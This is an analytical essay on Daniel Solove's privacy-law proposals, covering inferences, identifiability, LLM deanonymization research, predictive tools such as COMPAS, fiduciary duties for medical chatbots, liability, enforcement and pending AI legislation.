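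Solove argues that limits on collecting data do not cover inferences. Under one American law, for example, employers may not "request, require, or purchase" genetic information, but an employer with enough other data may be able to infer a health risk without doing any of these. Privacy notices often describe only the data a company collects, and rights to correct data seldom extend to what the company infers. Solove wants the law to treat inferred data like collected data, and to stop companies from using inferences to get around limits on confidential information.

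Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study technology regulation at Oxford, proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" in 2019. A company would have to justify a high-risk inference about someone before drawing it. Solove welcomes the idea but calls it far from enough, because people still could not foresee or control what companies know about them. Target's pregnancy-prediction score, for example, might be statistically sound and still reveal a pregnancy that a customer wanted to keep secret.

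But Wachter and Mittelstadt's test covers more than statistics. The company would also have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference and why the inference is acceptable for its purpose. A regulator could reject Target's score on those grounds even if it was accurate. Because the company would have to justify the inference first, the proposal is closer to the duties Solove favours than his criticism suggests.

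### Data without names

Privacy laws usually apply only to data about an identifiable person, so companies can escape many duties by removing names. In 2011 Paul Schwartz, a law professor at Berkeley, and Solove proposed a replacement for this all-or-nothing line, which they called PII 2.0 (PII stands for personally identifiable information). It has three classes:

- **Identified** data single out a particular person, and all the usual privacy duties apply.
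- **Identifiable** data could be linked to a person, but this is not significantly probable. The company must keep them secure, maintain their quality and be open about its practices. It need not offer access or correction, since it would have to identify people in order to do so.
- **Non-identifiable** data carry only a remote risk of identification and fall outside these duties.

Language models have made the boundary between anonymous and identifiable data much less stable. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues tested whether a model could match accounts belonging to the same person from their writing. One test matched accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, to LinkedIn profiles. The researchers could check the matches because the users had linked the accounts themselves. A model picked out revealing details, a search found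 similar profiles, and a model then compared the best candidates. With the system set so that 90% of its proposed matches were correct, it found up to 68% of the true matches across the tests. The best method without a language model found almost none.

People who link their accounts publicly may be less careful than those who want to stay anonymous, so the rate for the second group could be lower. Still, a forum archive that seemed anonymous in 2011 might now be identifiable, or close to identified, even though its text hasn't changed. Schwartz and Solove's scheme can handle this better than a fixed list of identifiers because it is based on how probable identification is. But a company would have to keep reassessing that probability, and it could not recall an archive it had already published.

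### Predictions

Hideyuki Matsumi, a privacy researcher in Brussels, and Solove argue in *The Prediction Society* (2025) that predictions about people need different rules from other inferences. An inference that a customer is pregnant is already true or false, and she could in principle prove it wrong. But a prediction that she will default on a loan is not yet true or false, so she can't use a right to correct inaccurate data to challenge it. They call this the unfalsifiability problem.

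Acting on the prediction makes it even harder to check. If the bank refuses the loan, nobody will find out whether she would have repaid it. If the prediction leads the bank to charge her a higher rate, the larger payments may cause her to default, and the prediction will then look correct in the bank's records. Matsumi and Solove call these the problems of preemptive intervention and self-fulfilling prophecy.

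Their fourth problem is fossilization. Predictions rely on the future resembling the past, so they can project past unfairness into the future. Amazon once tried to build a hiring algorithm from ten years of its own hiring data. Most people in the data were men, and the algorithm came to favour male applicants.

A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where scholars discuss new legal writing, praised a draft of the article but noted that others had already made most of its points. The reviewer added that the GDPR covers personal data whether or not the data are true, so European law does at least apply to predictions. The draft proposed expiry dates for predictions and some way for people to escape the consequences of unverifiable ones.

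Unfalsifiability is a serious problem for an individual, but less so for a regulator, who can compare many predictions with outcomes. If a tool gives 1,000 borrowers a 70% chance of default and only 400 default, its scores are badly wrong, even though no single borrower could have proved their own score wrong beforehand. This supports Solove's wider view that organisations should have to test their systems, but it is a poor reason to distrust predictions in general. In a May 2026 essay, Solove now takes a more sweeping position, calling AI predictions of human behaviour irreparably problematic and saying they should not be used in most circumstances.

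### The Loomis case

Solove's main example of a prediction harming someone is *State v. Loomis*. In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and using a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether someone will reoffend by comparing him with past offenders. It rated Loomis a high risk. The judge mentioned the rating when he refused probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

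Loomis argued that the score violated his right to an individualized sentence because it reflected what other people had done. He also could not check how the tool had produced the score, because the developer treated its method as a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his claims. It allowed judges to consider a score as long as the score did not determine whether someone went to prison or for how long, and it required future reports to warn judges of the tool's limitations.

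Solove says the prediction led to a significantly longer sentence, and that such tools punish people for crimes that others have committed. The first claim is doubtful, because the trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court found that he had independent reasons for it. But the judge's statement is hard to test, since even an honest judge may not know how much a high score affected him. The court relied on his discretion as a safeguard, though it could not see how he had used it.

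### Does a human reviewer help?

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), Solove and Matsumi question the idea that human decisions are so bad that algorithms must be an improvement. They accept that people are biased, inconsistent and slow, but object that algorithms change how decisions are made by giving more weight to whatever they can measure. A parole board might believe a prisoner who says he has reconciled with his family, but a risk tool will probably have no field for that information.

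A human reviewer may not supply what the algorithm leaves out. Solove cites research by Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, which found that people rely too heavily on automated advice and give extra weight to the factors it emphasises. Algorithms are valued for consistency and human judges for flexibility. A reviewer who departs from the algorithm's score often makes decisions less consistent, while one who always follows it adds nothing. The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions but lacks detailed guidance on how the reviewer should carry it out.

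Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". A company may therefore avoid the restriction by having an employee take part in the decision. Solove would apply the law whenever automation plays a material role. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap by ruling that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 then applies to the score even if the lender's employee takes part in the lending decision, although the court left open how strong the score's influence must be.

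By contrast, Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, argues that algorithms can reduce both error and unequal treatment because they do not use the mental shortcuts that mislead people. He relies on *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court, then simulated letting it decide whom to release. With the same number of people in jail, failures to appear would have fallen by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. The researchers found that the algorithm could also have reduced racial disparities in detention.

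The researchers faced the problem of preemptive intervention, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Judges were assigned cases more or less at random, and some released many more people than others. The researchers could therefore start with the defendants released by lenient judges, use the algorithm to select which of them to jail, and compare the results with those of stricter judges. So the problem Matsumi and Solove identify is real, but researchers can sometimes work around it.

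This is stronger evidence about error than anything Solove offers against it. His remaining objection is moral, that judges using a more accurate forecast still jail people for things they have not done. But New York's judges were already making such forecasts in their heads, and if the law allows detention on that basis, the people detained have an interest in accurate forecasts. The objection is stronger in sentencing, where a judge can punish someone for a past crime without predicting anything.

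The New York result also came from a simulation in which the algorithm had the final say. Kentucky tried the more usual arrangement in 2011, requiring judges to consider a risk score before deciding on bail. Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, found that releases rose only slightly and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Kentucky's judges seem to have deferred to the algorithm too little to get the benefits Sunstein expects, although Green worries that people defer too much.

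## What he wants the law to do instead

Solove wants the law to regulate companies directly, as it does with food, drugs and cars. In *Daniel Solove on Privacy, Technology, and the Rule of Law*, an interview by Hendrix (2025), he recalls that sellers once mixed formaldehyde into spoiling milk, and babies died. Shoppers no longer need to understand pasteurisation, because the law makes others responsible for keeping milk safe. He compares companies to sharks, which are neither good nor bad, and blames the law for giving companies the wrong incentives.

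In *On Privacy and Technology*, Solove argues at length for more regulation, but in a "radically new direction". A shorter version of the argument appeared in the Wall Street Journal in June 2026 as *How to Maintain Our Privacy in the AI Age*. Schneier on Security's *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era* (2026) lists the essay's five measures: rigorous data minimisation (collecting and keeping no more data than a purpose requires), fiduciary duties, liability for negligent or reckless design, liability for algorithms that cause harm, and review of new technologies by several affected groups. All five fit the societal structure model because none relies on users to read or refuse anything.

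### A chatbot with a patient's records

By January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had launched features that let their chatbots analyse a user's medical records. In response, Solove argued in TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* that such companies should owe users duties like a doctor's. In *Privacy, AI, and Tech Works Worth Your Attention*, Solove (2026) quotes a medical journal article explaining that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, does not limit what a chatbot company does with records that a patient has uploaded. American patients may mistakenly assume that it does.

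Suppose a woman uploads ten years of medical records and asks a chatbot whether a new painkiller is safe for her. Under data minimisation, the company could use her prescriptions and kidney tests to answer, but could not keep her therapist's notes for a future product. It is hard to decide what the company should be allowed to use and keep, because the relevant warning may be in a record that looked unimportant, and she may want the chatbot to remember her next month. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, observes that the memory that makes a chatbot useful also creates a record that police, litigants and hackers may obtain. Forbidding the company to use her records for advertising would be easier than deciding which pages the chatbot may read.

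The company would owe her a fiduciary duty of loyalty, so it could not steer her towards a painkiller whose maker paid for the recommendation. This is a realistic worry, since OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. The company would also have to keep her records confidential and tell her about its conflicts of interest. Solove would extend liability to anyone who induced a breach, and cites a 1965 case in which a court held an insurer liable for getting a doctor to betray a patient's confidence.

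Liability for negligent design would cover how the product works. Christakis found at least two chatbots in which clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides the user's refusal to let the company train on that conversation, without telling the user. If the woman clicked to show that an answer had helped, and her records became training data, she could argue that no careful designer would have given the button that effect. Solove compares such rules to building codes, which require a building to survive a hurricane but let the architect decide how. But engineers can test a building's strength, while people agree less about what counts as good software design. *By Design* (2026) finds that advocates of regulation "by design" use the term in very different ways.

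If the chatbot overlooked her kidney disease and recommended the painkiller, she could sue over the harm its algorithm caused. How much this adds to negligence law depends on whether she must prove the company was careless. That would be difficult, since even experts struggle to explain why a model gave a particular answer. Under strict liability she would not have to prove carelessness, but the company would pay for errors it could not reasonably have prevented.

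A group representing kidney patients might have spotted the danger before launch. Solove thinks the law could require developers to consider the views of affected people, expressed through such groups. But this duty is weak, because the company could listen to the patients and still launch the product unchanged.

### Whether a company can be loyal

Solove proposed fiduciary duties for companies that hold personal data in *The Digital Person* (2004). The idea became prominent after Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, took it up in 2016. Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen attacked it in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Tuch, 2021) summarises two of their objections: corporate law requires companies to put shareholders before customers, and the largest technology companies have too much to gain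 from users' data to be loyal to those users in practice. Khan and Pozen also feared that the idea would distract legislators from reducing the companies' size and power.

Solove replies that critics took the idea "far too literally", because he meant to borrow concepts from fiduciary law and adapt them to privacy. This largely answers the objection about shareholders, because legislators can write the new duties into a statute, and directors have to obey statutes even when breaking them would be more profitable.

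His reply doesn't answer the practical objection. If a company earns most of its money by targeting ads with personal data, a strict duty of loyalty would end its business and a mild one would change little. Solove acknowledges an "enormous conflict of interest" between such companies and their users, but doesn't say how much of the business should survive.

Supporters of the idea recognise that it needs more detail. Richards and Hartzog (2022), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, say nobody can judge whether the duty is a good idea without knowing what it would require. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, would make the duties depend on how an AI system is presented. A company that marketed its chatbot as a health adviser would owe users more than a company whose users had merely decided to trust it.

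Solove's version is much broader. In 2004 he applied it even to companies that gather data about people they have never dealt with, and admitted that this was "radical" because those people had entrusted nothing to them. This breadth weakens one of the idea's legal advantages. Balkin argues that the First Amendment lets the government regulate fiduciaries more strictly because of their special relationship with the people they serve. The chatbot company has such a relationship with the woman, but Clearview has none with the people in its photographs.

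### The harm and risk approach

Solove would scale legal duties to the harm that a use of data causes or may cause. A restaurant would need few safeguards if it used its list of pizza orders to deliver pizza, since duties fit for medical records would be excessive there. It would need many more if it sold the list to a health insurer.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, takes a similar approach. It bans some uses of AI, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, and leaves most others largely alone. Solove calls the focus on harm and risk a step in the right direction and wants privacy law to adopt it generally. He shares Kaminski's concern that risk regulation is poorly suited to individual harms that are hard to measure, so he also wants injured people to have a way to obtain redress.

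The EU AI Act's bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August. Most of its high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A chatbot sold for diagnosis would probably fall into the second group. A general chatbot might not count as high-risk at all, even if someone uploaded her medical records to it.

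Solove leaves several questions about the approach open, including who should assess the risk. Most laws let companies assess themselves, which he likens to consulting a fox about the danger to the chickens. The AI Act lets the providers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance. Solove wants audits to include a substantial independent element but does not settle who should provide it.

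He is also undecided about whether companies should have to disclose their assessments. Disclosure would make it harder for companies to write a cursory assessment and then ignore it, but it might lead them to write for public relations instead of frankly. California's privacy law provides for companies to send their assessments to a regulator, which partly reduces that risk.

General-purpose models are even harder to assess, because the same model that reads the woman's records also writes sales emails. Solove cites Josephine Wolff, William Lehr and Christopher Yoo, who think it nearly impossible to assess the risks of such a model meaningfully. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but regulators can't tell from that number what happens to medical records. They could learn more by assessing the medical feature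 separately from the underlying model.

Solove worries that review before release could become a licensing system with long waits, and that review afterwards could come too late. He compares AI with industries that are regulated in different ways. Drug makers need approval before they sell a new drug, but American carmakers certify their own compliance with safety standards, and regulators can order a recall later. A medical chatbot seems closer to a drug than to a car. Requiring approval for every update to a general chatbot would be much harder to justify.

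### Getting courts to recognise harm

Liability will not deter a company if courts refuse to accept that its conduct hurt anyone. Citron and Solove (2022) argue in *Privacy Harms* that American courts often recognize harm only when the victim has lost money or been physically injured. Many privacy violations, such as sending an unwanted email or breaking a promise not to share data, do little harm to each person, but the total harm can be large when thousands of companies do this to millions of people. Even where Congress has set a minimum payment for victims, courts may demand proof of harm. The Supreme Court did so for the federal Privacy Act in 2004, and in 2012 it ruled that emotional distress was not enough.

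Citron and Solove identify seven types of harm that courts should recognise: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, harm to autonomy, discrimination and harm to relationships. If the chatbot company gave the woman's records to an advertiser, she might lose no money, but she could claim distress and thwarted expectations, which they class as a harm to autonomy. They also think some lawsuits should not require proof of harm, because they are meant to deter violations rather than compensate victims.

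*TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the case about people wrongly flagged as potential terrorists, shows how much money can depend on this question. TransUnion, a credit agency, had compared only their names with a government list. Solove and Citron (2021) report in *Standing and Privacy Harms* that a jury awarded each of 8,185 people $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, or about $60 million altogether. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses could sue in federal court over the agency's careless procedures, which excluded the other 6,332. At the jury's rates, the award would have fallen to about $13.6 million, although TransUnion had used the same careless method on everyone.

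Solove and Citron argue that the excluded people were harmed too, since anyone who knew of the label might put off applying for a loan or job until the agency removed it. This is a good argument for people who knew, because there is no record of an application they never made. It does not apply to people who never found out, so the case for liability in their case has to rest on deterrence. The Court noted a lack of evidence that anyone except Ramirez had opened the agency's letters.

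### Who would bring the cases

Developers may also struggle to predict what will legally count as an "unreasonable risk", one of the limits Solove puts on murky consent. American Action Forum's *A Primer on Data Privacy Enforcement Options* warns that an overly broad definition of harm could create uncertainty and deter innovation.

Solove's best answer comes from *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), in which he and Hartzog examined the FTC's privacy cases, nearly all of which had ended in settlements. A settlement does not bind other companies, but their lawyers study it to learn what the agency will object to. Solove and Hartzog argued that the settlements had come to work like common law, the rules that judges build up case by case, and had made vague standards such as "reasonable" security much more specific. "Unreasonable risk" could become more specific in the same way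 if there were enough cases.

The FTC is unlikely to bring enough enforcement actions by itself. Solove told Vermont legislators in *Enforcing Privacy Law* (2026), testimony summarising his January 2026 draft, that the agency brought 101 internet privacy actions between 2009 and 2019, or about ten a year. It had 61 staff working on privacy in 2020, while Ireland's data protection authority had 150 employees in 2023 and Germany's had 745. The FTC also faces political limits. When it tried to restrict advertising to children in the 1970s, Congress cut its funding and took away its most efficient way of making rules.

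Solove concludes that private lawsuits are essential. They don't add to the government's payroll, can force companies to disclose internal documents, and continue when a new administration loses interest. He thinks the lack of a general right to sue is a "fatal flaw" in nearly all the state consumer privacy laws passed since 2018. State courts could also hear many cases that *TransUnion* keeps out of federal court.

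The Institute for Legal Reform, part of the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that private suits let plaintiffs' lawyers set national policy instead of expert regulators. Solove replies that regulators should not be the only ones who decide which cases matter. He says the evidence does not support claims of runaway litigation, and that judges can reduce excessive awards. In his testimony he also mentions the complaint that lawsuits mainly enrich lawyers, but he does not answer it directly. When he announced an earlier draft of *Privacy Harms*, he wrote that class actions "often enrich lawyers but fail to achieve meaningful deterrence".

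In *Congress Should Ax Privacy Bill For Not Shielding Consumers* (2026), Levitt and Keller, who represent plaintiffs, point to recent jury verdicts against Google and Meta. In one of these cases, a jury awarded about $425 million against Google in September 2025 for collecting data on people's use of apps after they had turned tracking off. That is roughly the FTC's budget for 2025, so it could plausibly deter other companies. But the class contained about 98 million people, so the award comes to little more than $4 each before legal fees. Class actions may therefore serve Solove's goal of deterrence much better than his goal of compensation.

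### Deleting a model

Fining a company or ordering it to delete data will achieve little if it keeps a valuable model trained on that data. In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete "any models or algorithms" it had developed with improperly collected data. Solove thinks this remedy can be appropriate when most of the training data was improper or the algorithm does considerable harm, but excessive when the company misused one person's data. He finds it hard to imagine any regulator ordering a company such as OpenAI to delete a hugely popular model worth billions.

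In 2023 the FTC used this remedy against a large company, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. It banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms built from them. Rite Aid could still sell medicine without facial recognition, but a similar order against OpenAI would require it to delete the models its business depends on.

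The FTC is now investigating AI developers too. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026) reported that Anthropic had warned of significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC is therefore willing to investigate very large AI companies under its existing powers, but this does not yet contradict Solove, who doubted that it would destroy their main product.

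### Congress, the states and Brussels

Members of Congress had made three major AI proposals by early December 2026, and none had become law. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, the kind of licensing that worries Solove. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

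The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to Solove's liability proposal. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which might help a stranger whose data an AI agent leaked. It would be less useful to the woman with the painkiller, who is a user of the chatbot, or to anyone whose records a company sold on purpose. Solove's plan covers those ordinary commercial uses of data as well as a model's mistakes.

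None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, and Solove would welcome that. On TeachPrivacy (2026), he called Congress's attempts to ban state AI regulation "silly" and criticised an executive order by President Trump that threatened states over their AI laws. He is critical of the states' privacy laws, which he told Hendrix people should send back to the kitchen like a bad meal. But he expects even less from Congress, and a federal ban would stop states from improving on their first attempts.

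He also opposes the EU's plans to loosen its rules. In TeachPrivacy's *Regulation of Privacy*, he calls it "magical thinking" to believe that cutting back the GDPR and the AI Act will make AI companies appear. But he and Hartzog have also complained that companies meet some of the GDPR's duties with perfunctory paperwork, and Europe could drop some of this without losing much protection. His objection is stronger against changes that would let companies do more with people's data.

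### The cost to innovation

Solove argues that regulation steers innovation rather than stifling it. Carmakers once insisted that safer cars were unaffordable and that nobody wanted them, but they developed better cars when the law required it. In TeachPrivacy's *Privacy and AI Deregulation is the Wrong Answer*, he adds that Silicon Valley has flourished under some of America's strongest privacy laws. He also cites Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, who blames Europe's shortage of large technology companies on causes such as scarce funding and harsh bankruptcy laws.

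The Silicon Valley example is weak. California's main consumer privacy law took effect in 2020, long after Google and Facebook had become giants, although the state's AI industry has grown since then. There is also evidence on the other side. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that the GDPR had driven about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Some of those apps may have depended on data they had no good reason to collect, and Solove could count their disappearance as a success, but this is less likely to explain the whole fall in new apps.

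Dickinson argues that new technology laws protect established companies and suppress experimentation. Solove answers that regulation protects responsible companies from reckless competitors. That protection helps a careful company already in the market more than a start-up that cannot yet afford lawyers. The harm and risk approach would spare a start-up with a low-risk product much of the legal cost, but one building a medical chatbot would face nearly the same duties as OpenAI with far less money to meet them.
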